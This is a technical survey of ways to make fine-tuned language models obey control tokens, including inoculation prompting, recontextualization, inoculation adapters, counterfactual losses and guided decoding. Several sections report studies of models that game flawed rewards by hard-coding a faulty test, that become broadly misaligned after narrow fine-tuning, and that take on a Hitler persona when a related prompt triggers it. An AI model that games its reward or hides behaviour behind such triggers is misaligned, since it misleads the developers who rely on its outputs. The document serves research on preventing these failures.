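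This method is called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed it independently, each in a paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

Unlike a control token, the instruction is the same in every training example, so it carries no information within the training set. It works because the model learned its meaning before fine-tuning. The instruction makes long headlines probable from the start, which leaves less error for training to correct. Tan and colleagues think that making the trait less surprising to the model reduces the pressure to change its general behaviour.

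In their simplest experiment, they rewrote the answers to a set of school mathematics problems in Spanish, all in capital letters. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and tested it on general requests without the instruction. The model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When they trained it with an instruction to use capitals instead, the model wrote Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

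A repeat of the experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After training with the Spanish instruction, the model answered in capitalised English 35% of the time under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and 75% of the time when the prompt also said "Be concise". When trained without inoculation, it did so at most 2% of the time. No training example contained capitalised English, so the inoculated model had separated capitalisation from Spanish, even though the two always occurred together in training. But adding two words to the prompt more than doubled the rate, which suggests that the separation was fragile.

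In another of their datasets, the instruction works more like a control token. Half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half carried the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". The instruction saves a full bit in predicting the language, because its presence or absence determines which language follows. When trained without the instruction, the model later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When trained with the instruction on the Spanish half, it reliably answered in French if the prompt didn't request a language.

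The main practical use so far is against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause this. The models then gave misaligned answers much less often in ordinary use, but they still wrote insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described the broad misbehaviour but not the coding habit.

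The instruction's wording matters. Telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical instruction with no mention of errors did not. "You are evil" was much less effective than instructions containing the word "malicious".

### Describing a shortcut

In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training set, every review that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0 to 2. The test set reversed this pattern, so a model that used mentions of ambiance as a shortcut would do badly.

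During training, they told the model about the pattern, for example that reviews in the ambiance category are more positive than others. Their best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions that attributed the pattern to food or shoe size did much worse. When they repeated the true description at test time, the model relied more on the shortcut, as expected if training had tied the shortcut to the instruction.

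A developer could try the same with headlines by stating in the training prompt that articles of this kind usually have long headlines, then leaving that statement out when the model is used. The developer would have to know the shortcut in advance. The experiment also used ratings rather than generated text, so it gives little idea of how well this would work for headlines.

Wichers and colleagues explain the effect with a rough formula. Let T be how strongly a model shows a trait. Before training, its level with the instruction is Tₛ, and the training data push it towards a level T* under that instruction. The level without the instruction then changes by

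$$\Delta T = k\,(T^* - T_s),$$

where k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

For example, suppose a model writes long headlines 40% of the time, and every headline in the training set is long. Ordinary training would raise the share to 100%. Suppose also that before training, the instruction alone raises the share to 90%, and that k is 0.8. Training with the instruction then adds 0.8 × (100 − 90) = 8 points, so the trained model writes long headlines 48% of the time without the instruction. If the instruction were weaker and raised the share only to 50%, the trained model would write them 80% of the time without it.

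The formula predicts that the more strongly an instruction brings out the trait before training, the better it will suppress the trait afterwards. In four comparisons, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The formula is incomplete, though, because in a fifth comparison the instructions reduced the misbehaviour the model learned even though none of them had made it misbehave before training.

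This explanation also predicts that an instruction can keep the model from learning a desired trait if it brings out that trait along with the undesired one. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief. Asking for brevity during training suppressed brevity and kept nearly all the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy, apparently because playful answers tend to be empathetic too.

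### When the instruction is false

Inoculation prompting corrects a label only if the training output has the trait the prompt asks for. If a developer puts "Write a long headline" before every article, the examples with short headlines contradict the instruction.

Wichers and colleagues tested this extreme by adding their instructions to clean data, in which no output showed the unwanted behaviour. Performance on the tasks did not drop significantly. They also ran IFEval, a general test of instruction following, on two of the models. The score stayed the same for the model trained on coding problems but fell for the one trained on polite replies to Reddit posts. The Reddit model's training data had paired those polite replies with instructions to be mean or harassing.

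Even on the toxic Reddit data, the inoculated model was less harassing than the ordinary one when asked for a mean reply. The replies in that data averaged 0.36 on a harassment scale from 0 to 1, so many may have been milder than instructed, which would have taught the model a weaker meaning of "mean". This is only one possible explanation, and other models in the study showed no such change or became more compliant with bad instructions.

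### Related prompts bring the trait back

Inoculation leaves the trait in the model and ties it to the instruction. That is the goal for a control token, but it is a weakness for a trait that nobody should be able to trigger. Other instructions can also trigger the trait. Tan and colleagues found that a model inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave misaligned answers under "You are evil", as expected, but also under "You write secure code".

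In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers fit Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions required an unusual answer format. When a later question used that format, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time.

The next experiment used ten models trained with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, most never or almost never claimed to be Hitler. With it, the rate was close to 100%, well above the rate for models trained without inoculation. The persona also appeared under "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even under "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs, from 0% to 90% for the prompt about being funny. With a different inoculation, about a well-known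 person of the twentieth century, the persona appeared only under prompts very similar to that inoculation.

Opposite prompts work as triggers, possibly because the unusual answer format never appeared in training with a different prompt about roleplaying. Every training example carried the same instruction, so for questions in that format, the data fit "adopt the persona when the prompt mentions roleplaying" as well as "adopt the persona when the prompt asks for an unexpected character." A control token avoids some of this ambiguity when its training set also contains the opposite token with the opposite output.

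Leakage was often lower when the model had written its own training outputs. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each set of answers, using the same instruction. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. After training on its own answers, the model gave no misaligned answers under variants of the instruction with a harmless or opposite meaning.

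A plausible reason is that the model's own answers already show how it responds to the instruction, so training on them changes little. The researchers had to discard every answer containing a word that begins with "a" to leave the model something to learn. However, in a similar test, self-generated pairs helped DeepSeek-V3.1 a good deal, but not Qwen3-32B.

Including written reasoning also helped. After training on Qwen's answers with their reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact instruction 3.1% of the time, compared with 6.3% after training on the same answers without the reasoning. The reasoning may help by stating that the user wants a wrong answer, which makes the label more explicit.

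Anthropic reported a more favourable result, with inoculation prompting cutting emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its production reinforcement learning. In that training, the model wrote its own outputs and reasoned before answering, and Dubiński and colleagues suggest that both differences may have contributed. But Anthropic tested the model without the inoculation instruction, so the figure is little evidence of how easily a related prompt would bring the misalignment back.

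### Which prompts work as triggers

A prompt's wording poorly predicts whether it will bring a trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts by the model's internal activations just before it begins its answer.

Kwon and colleagues inoculated two sizes of Qwen2.5 against emergent misalignment, using five datasets of bad advice. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation instruction. The researchers then tried many other prompts and compared two ways of predicting which would bring the misaligned behaviour back most often. One measured how similar a prompt's activations were to the average activations on the inoculated training examples, and the other measured how similar the prompt's text was to the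 instruction's. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Suppressed behaviour and model size | Similar activations | Similar text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity doesn't reliably predict whether two instructions will produce similar outputs, as the capital letters show. An instruction never to use capitals is worded much like an instruction to use them, but calls for the opposite output. A request for a public announcement may well produce capitals, even though it shares little wording with an instruction to use them.

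Kwon and colleagues point out that the result is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the activations cause the behaviour to return. They also used the layer of each model where the correlation was highest, which gave their measure an advantage. The measure is still useful for choosing which prompts to test first, since nobody can test them all.

### Replacing the instruction with an adapter

If related wording works as a trigger, one response is to elicit the trait without words. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this with the small matrices that LoRA adds to a model. They first train one set of matrices, the inoculation adapter, on the unwanted trait alone. They then keep that adapter attached and frozen while they train a second one, the task adapter, on task data that show both the wanted and the unwanted trait. They remove the inoculation adapter before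 deployment and keep only the task adapter.

The inoculation adapter works by the same logic as an instruction. It already produces the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the task adapter to learn it. But once the inoculation adapter is removed, a user can't restore it with a prompt.

The method also works for traits that no instruction can bring out. In one test, the training answers were in French and encrypted with a cipher the model couldn't use on request. The developer wanted the model to learn only the French. Inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher. With the adapters, the model did not reliably learn the cipher but did learn to write French, even though the training data contained no unencrypted French.

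Riché and colleagues report that the basic version produced fewer and much weaker surprising triggers than inoculation prompting, but also kept less of the wanted trait. A variant that kept more of the trait had several surprising triggers, so the developer has to balance keeping the trait against avoiding triggers. Averaged over nine setups, their methods offered the best combinations of suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, but the confidence intervals were too wide to establish the size of the advantage.

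### Recontextualization

Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, change the prompt on purpose so that it no longer fits a well-behaved output. Their aim is to keep a model from exploiting a flawed reward. The method has three steps:

1. The model writes outputs under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, such as "You should always write a general solution and never hard code test cases."
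2. The flawed reward scores them as usual.
3. The developer trains on the rewarded outputs under a prompt that permits or requests the misbehaviour.

The table of headlines shows what this swap does. If an output misbehaves despite the discouraging prompt, the new prompt describes it correctly, and the model learns to associate the misbehaviour with permission, as in inoculation prompting. If the output is well behaved, the new prompt contradicts it, and the model learns to behave well even when told it doesn't have to. The developer wants both effects and doesn't need to know which outputs misbehave.

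In one experiment, each task came with a crude evaluation criterion, such as whether the answer contains certain keywords. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 answers per task, kept the one that best satisfied the criterion, and fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. A judge then rated new answers from 0 to 10 on how far they exploited such criteria.

Exploitation increased when generation and training used the same prompt, whether that prompt was neutral, discouraging or encouraging. When generation used a discouraging prompt and training used an encouraging one, exploitation fell about 0.3 points below its starting level and quality remained high. A general instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than one that named the exact trick for each task, and irrelevant instructions did not help.

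In the second experiment, the model wrote short programs and could see three tests for each, the first of which was always wrong. The reward counted passed tests, so it favoured programs that special-cased the faulty test. After ordinary training, up to about a third of the model's solutions did this. When the model instead generated solutions under the instruction "never hard code" and was trained on them under an instruction to do anything to pass the tests, about 11% of its solutions special-cased the faulty test and more than 53% were correct.

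The direction of the swap matters. When the researchers generated outputs with a prompt that encouraged misbehavior, then removed the encouragement for training, the model learned to misbehave without being asked. In one case, this happened even though the reward labelled every output correctly. One explanation is that an output can have the right result and still contain reasoning about how to cheat. Similarly, requesting long headlines and then training on them with no token makes long headlines the default.

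### The cost to instruction following

A model trained on outputs that contradict their instructions may learn to follow instructions less often. If only a tenth of the programs trained under "do anything to pass the tests" contain a special case, a model that fits those data perfectly will cheat a tenth of the time when told to cheat. The recontextualized models were harder to get to misbehave on request. Azarbal and colleagues describe this resistance as part of what the method teaches. It can also be a nuisance, for example to a developer who wants a model to cheat to find the holes in a coding environment.

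The researchers' 2025 results also showed slightly worse performance on unrelated instructions. In the experiment with crude criteria, ordinary training improved general instruction following, while recontextualized training improved it less or slightly reduced it. In another experiment, on flattery, recontextualized models scored about 2% lower on IFEval than ordinarily trained ones. IFEval averages over many kinds of instruction, so compliance with the particular instruction that training contradicted could have changed much more than the overall score.

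The researchers acknowledged the objection that behaviour trained this way can end up disconnected from the input. One suggested remedy is to change the prompt only when a classifier that takes little compute flags the output as misbehaviour. Each new prompt would then describe its output, so the method would only make corrections. The researchers agreed that this could limit the damage, but replied that the classifier may miss the same behaviour that the reward misses. They proposed a very low threshold for flagging, which would catch more misbehaviour but also give more good outputs a prompt that contradicts them. Their first experiments with such a classifier gave no clear result.

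The mildest version of the method generates outputs under a discouraging prompt and trains on them under a neutral one, so no label is false. In the flattery experiment, this version did best on a general test of answer quality. For headlines, it would mean requesting short ones and then training on them without a token. The model would write short headlines by default, but it would learn nothing about what the "short" and "long" tokens mean.

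## Changing the training objective or the decoding

A developer can also leave the training examples unchanged and instead change the loss or how the trained model picks words. Gu and colleagues, for example, pre-trained the decoder by blanking out the source sentence for the first part of training. Other remedies penalize the model for ignoring the control token, or strengthen the token's influence during generation.

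### A hidden cause of both attribute and text

Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, start from a causal model of the data. In their main example, a language model writes a short customer review *y* given only the sentiment *a* that a user requests. They selected Yelp reviews so that 90% of restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of reviews of other businesses were negative. The kind of business is part of a hidden confounder *z*, which influences both the sentiment and the text.

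An ordinary model learns

$$p(y \mid a) = \sum_z p(y \mid a, z)\, p(z \mid a).$$

The last factor carries the correlation into the output. If half of all reviews are about restaurants, a model asked for a positive review writes about a restaurant 90% of the time. Hu and Li generate instead from

$$p(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_z p(y \mid a, z)\, p(z),$$

where do(a) means that somebody sets the attribute instead of observing it. Because p(z) doesn't depend on the request, only half of the positive reviews are then about restaurants.

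This formula corrects a different fault from the headline model's. The ordinary review model may well write a positive review on request, but it also changes the subject. For a headline model, the article sets the subject, so there is no average over subjects to correct. The part of this work that applies to headlines is a problem Hu and Li had to solve in training.

### Why the model could ignore the attribute

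Hu and Li train an encoder to infer the unobserved variable z from each review, and a second network to reconstruct the review from z and the attribute a. Because the review reveals its own sentiment, the encoder can store that sentiment in z. If it does, H(a|z) is zero, and the second network can reconstruct every training review without using a. One term in their base objective even rewards the encoder when z predicts the attribute.

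This is an extreme case of a model ignoring its control token, because the competing input, z, comes from the text that the model has to predict. At generation time z is random, so if it happens to encode a complaint, the model writes a complaint, whatever sentiment the user requested. Hu and Li point out that this problem is rare in causal models of medical treatment, because you can't tell from an outcome such as "cured" which drug the patient took.

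Three added losses each use a counterfactual review. To create it, the encoder infers a latent variable z from a real review, and the model generates a new review from the same z with the opposite sentiment.

- The attribute loss uses a classifier to check that the new review has the opposite sentiment, so the model can no longer ignore a.
- The confounder loss runs the encoder on the new review and penalises any difference from the original z, so that everything except the sentiment stays the same.
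- The proxy loss applies to the few reviews with a known business category. The z inferred from the new review must still predict that category.

The attribute loss isn't enough by itself, because its classifier was trained on the same skewed reviews. The classifier was only 83% accurate on a balanced test set, and it presumably associated words about food with positive reviews. A model can get a higher score from it by turning a complaint about a shop into a restaurant review. The other two losses penalise this change of subject.

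Hu and Li also tested the method on short biographies, where the requested attribute was gender and the confounder was occupation. Gender and occupation group matched in 95% of the training examples. In the table, bias is the share of outputs in which the confounder matches the requested attribute as it usually did in training, so 50% means no correlation.

| | Reviews: control accuracy | Reviews: bias | Biographies: control accuracy | Biographies: bias |
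|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 79.1% | 78.7% | 95.5% | 84.7% |
| Attribute loss only | 91.1% | 89.2% | 97.3% | 70.1% |
| All three losses | 96.3% | 59.8% | 99.2% | 62.4% |

The ordinary review model seems to have learned the whole correlation. The classifier that detects the category is right 85% of the time, so a true match of 90% would be measured as about 78% (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15). Training with the attribute loss alone improved control on the reviews but increased the bias. It reduced the bias on the biographies, where the classifier was more accurate (91% on balanced data), so training with a biased classifier doesn't always increase bias.

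Human raters, who read 100 reviews per model, put control at 97% and bias at 56% for the full method. A baseline that also received category labels, most of them predicted, scored 80% for control and 73% for bias. On the biographies, the method raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, from 17.0 to 32.0. The raters noticed less of a difference in the biographies, scoring fluency at 4.25 out of 5 for the method and 4.43 for the baseline with labels.

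A second task is closer to headlines because the model has to rewrite a given review with the opposite sentiment, so every request is mismatched with the input. Two earlier methods often returned the review unchanged, and their control accuracy was 44.1% and 35.3%. The full method reached 77.0%. The attribute loss alone reached 75.0%, so the other two losses contributed little to control here, though they lowered the bias from 67.8% to 61.4%.

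The developer still has to know what the confounder is and label it for some examples. Hu and Li used category labels for 10,000 of 510,000 reviews, and only about 1,000 of those went against the usual pattern.

### Penalising the same output under different tokens

Another approach adds a loss that penalises the model when an output is as probable under the wrong instruction as under the right one. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes such a loss in a method built on relabelling. The model attempts reasoning problems under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". If an answer is wrong, the method changes "correct" to "wrong" in the instruction and trains the model on the relabelled example.

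They then add a contrastive loss. For output i in a batch, with instruction c and problem x, it is

$$-\log \frac{p(y_i \mid c_i, x_i)}{\sum_k p(y_i \mid c_k, x_k)}.$$

Zhang and colleagues want to stop the model from giving the same output under different instructions. The loss is low when an output is much more probable in its own context than in the contexts of the other examples. But the other examples usually have different problems as well as different instructions, so the model can often lower the loss by attending to the problem alone.

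Their method averaged about 68% over twelve tasks, compared with about 56% for training only on the correct answers. How much the contrastive loss contributed is unknown, because their ablation removes only three other components, one at a time. They also tested the model only with the instruction to give correct answers, so the results can't show whether it distinguishes the two instructions.

For headlines, a developer could fix the weakness by holding the article constant and varying only the token:

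$$-\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{\sum_{c'} p(y \mid c', x)}.$$

With two tokens, a model that ignores them gives each headline the same probability under both, so the fraction is one half and the loss is 1 bit. A model that always obeys has a loss of 0. Obeying the tokens therefore lowers the loss by a full bit for every headline, even for articles whose headlines are long 99% of the time, where it would lower the ordinary loss by only 0.08 bits on average. This works because the formula leaves out p(c|x), the probability of the token given the article. If the formula included that factor, the model could again do well by guessing the token from the article.

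If every "petfinder" headline in the data is short, overlap fails, but the loss still lowers the probability of those headlines under "long". However, it teaches the model only what not to write. Because the data contain no long headlines for these articles, the model could satisfy the loss by producing nonsense under "long".

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained GPT-2 medium on film reviews with a similar loss, which compares the same text under opposite control codes. Their model had no separate input to compete with the code. They had it continue passages from books and asked people to rate the tone from 1 to 5. The gap in ratings between positive and negative requests grew from 0.63 points to 1.21. This is encouraging, but it rests on 50 prompts, and perplexity also rose. With either loss, most continuations still read like film reviews.

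### Raising the token's influence during decoding

In classifier-free guidance, which began in image generation, the software runs the model with and without the request and exaggerates the difference. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to language models. For a candidate next word w, with the preceding words left out of the notation, the headline version is

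$$\log \hat p(w) = \log p(w \mid x) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(w \mid c, x) - \log p(w \mid x)\big],$$

after which the software rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary generation, and larger values exaggerate the token's effect.

Suppose that the model has written "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail" and has two candidates for what comes next: a question mark, which would end the headline, and "to", which would lengthen it. Without a token, it gives the question mark 20% and "to" 80%. The token "short" changes this to 30% and 70%. With γ = 3, the scores before rescaling are

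$$0.2 \times \left(\tfrac{0.3}{0.2}\right)^3 = 0.675, \qquad 0.8 \times \left(\tfrac{0.7}{0.8}\right)^3 \approx 0.536,$$

so the question mark now has a probability of 56%, and the model is more likely to stop than to continue.

GeDi, the decoding method of Krause and colleagues, multiplies each word's probability by the chance that the text so far, with that word added, belongs to the requested class:

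$$p_w(w) \propto p_{\text{LM}}(w)\; p(c \mid w)^{\omega}, \qquad p(c \mid w) = \frac{p(w \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} p(w \mid c')}.$$

The fraction is Bayes' rule for equally likely classes, leaving out the length correction that the method also uses. A small model trained with control codes supplies p(w|c), and a larger model supplies p_LM. One run of the small model per code scores every word in the vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each word.

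Chai and colleagues adapted this to tasks with an input x. Their version, GeDi+x, uses the ordinary control-token model for both factors, so every probability also depends on x. In the headline example, if "long" gives the question mark 10% and "to" 90%, then p(c|w) for "short" is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for the question mark and 0.7/1.6 ≈ 0.44 for "to". With ω = 1, the question mark ends up at 42%. Classifier-free guidance with γ = 2 gives the same figure, because the prediction without a token here is the average of the predictions with the two tokens. When that is true, GeDi+x with strength ω matches guidance with γ = 1 + ω for the first word.

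| | Token raises the question mark from 20% to 30% | Token has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 30% | 20% |
| γ = 2, or ω = 1 | 42% | 20% |
| γ = 3, or ω = 2 | 56% | 20% |
| γ = 5, or ω = 4 | 79% | 20% |

In the right-hand column, the bracket in the guidance formula is zero for both words at every value of γ. GeDi+x multiplies both words' probabilities by one half, which the rescaling cancels.

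Between these extremes, guidance helps least where the token has the least effect on the model's output. Suppose "short" multiplies the odds of a short headline by 9 for one kind of article and by only 1.2 for another. In an idealised calculation that applies guidance to whole headlines, γ = 3 cubes these factors, giving 729 and about 1.7. Overall control accuracy would rise, but the second kind of article would still mostly get long headlines.

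Guidance is better suited to wrong labels. In the earlier example, where 5% of headlines are short and tags are right 90% of the time, an ideal model asked for a short headline writes one only 32% of the time. Guidance with γ = 2 raises this to 81% in the same idealised calculation. The tags are unreliable but still shift the probabilities in the right direction, and guidance can amplify that shift without new data.

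Sanchez and colleagues used guidance to correct a model that seemed to ignore an instruction. They told GPT4All, an open chat model, to respond enthusiastically to a question about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It gave a flat summary under ordinary decoding but began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" with γ = 5. Guidance can only amplify an effect the instruction already has, so the instruction must already have made enthusiastic words somewhat more probable. A single output that doesn't follow its token therefore doesn't prove that the token has no effect. As with reward tokens, the developer can check by comparing word probabilities, in this case under "short" and "long".

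Strong guidance also distorts the rest of the text. On a set of mathematics problems, a little guidance raised the share of correct answers. Stronger guidance still produced answers in the right format, but more of them were wrong. Guidance also roughly doubles the computation, because the model runs twice for each word.

If every training example carried a token, there is also the problem that the headline model never learned to write without one. Developers of image generators avoid this by dropping the request from some training examples. Sennrich and colleagues similarly left half of their labelled sentences unmarked. Alternatively, the developer can use the opposite token instead of no token and exaggerate the difference between "short" and "long".

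### Decoding methods compared

Chai and colleagues compared GeDi and GeDi+x with PPLM, which steers the model with a separate attribute classifier. At each word, PPLM calculates how small changes to the model's activations would affect the classifier's score, then adjusts the activations to raise that score. The table gives control accuracy and, for the ads, the number of outputs per second on one GPU.

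| | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Ads | Ads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 78.0% | 76.5% | 68.1% | 150 |
| PPLM | 76.3% | 74.7% | 69.3% | 0.38 |
| GeDi | 78.5% | 74.9% | 83.3% | 8 |
| GeDi+x | 82.7% | 83.7% | 77.9% | 8 |

GeDi+x did as well as FAST on headlines and about three points worse on the other two tasks. It used the ordinary model with no further training, which shows that the ordinary model had learned more about its tokens than was evident from its usual outputs. As with FAST, there are no separate figures for mismatched requests, so the gain may have come mostly from articles where the token already had a clear effect.

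The comparison understates PPLM's performance because PPLM picked the most probable word at each step, while the others used beam search. On meta-reviews, the ordinary model reached only 70% when it also picked the most probable word each time, so PPLM's steering added nearly five points. PPLM was also almost 400 times slower than ordinary decoding.

PPLM and the original GeDi can work even if the main model ignores its token, because a separate model supplies the steering. In this comparison, GeDi's main model had no token at all. Its steering model was given the token but not the input, so it couldn't use the input as a shortcut. But it could learn anything else that texts with the same token have in common, including their subjects, and steer the output towards those features. This may partly explain why GeDi's ROUGE-1 score on the ads was 23.2, well below the 27.8 of ordinary decoding,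 despite the highest control accuracy in the table. GeDi+x scored 27.7 on the ads but lost 1.5 points on meta-reviews.

Hu and Li saw a similar loss when they used GeDi as a baseline on the Yelp reviews. GeDi raised control accuracy by less than two points, to 80.9%, while perplexity rose from 50.4 to 83.2. In 2024, Liang and colleagues still listed reduced fluency among the main problems of controllable generation.
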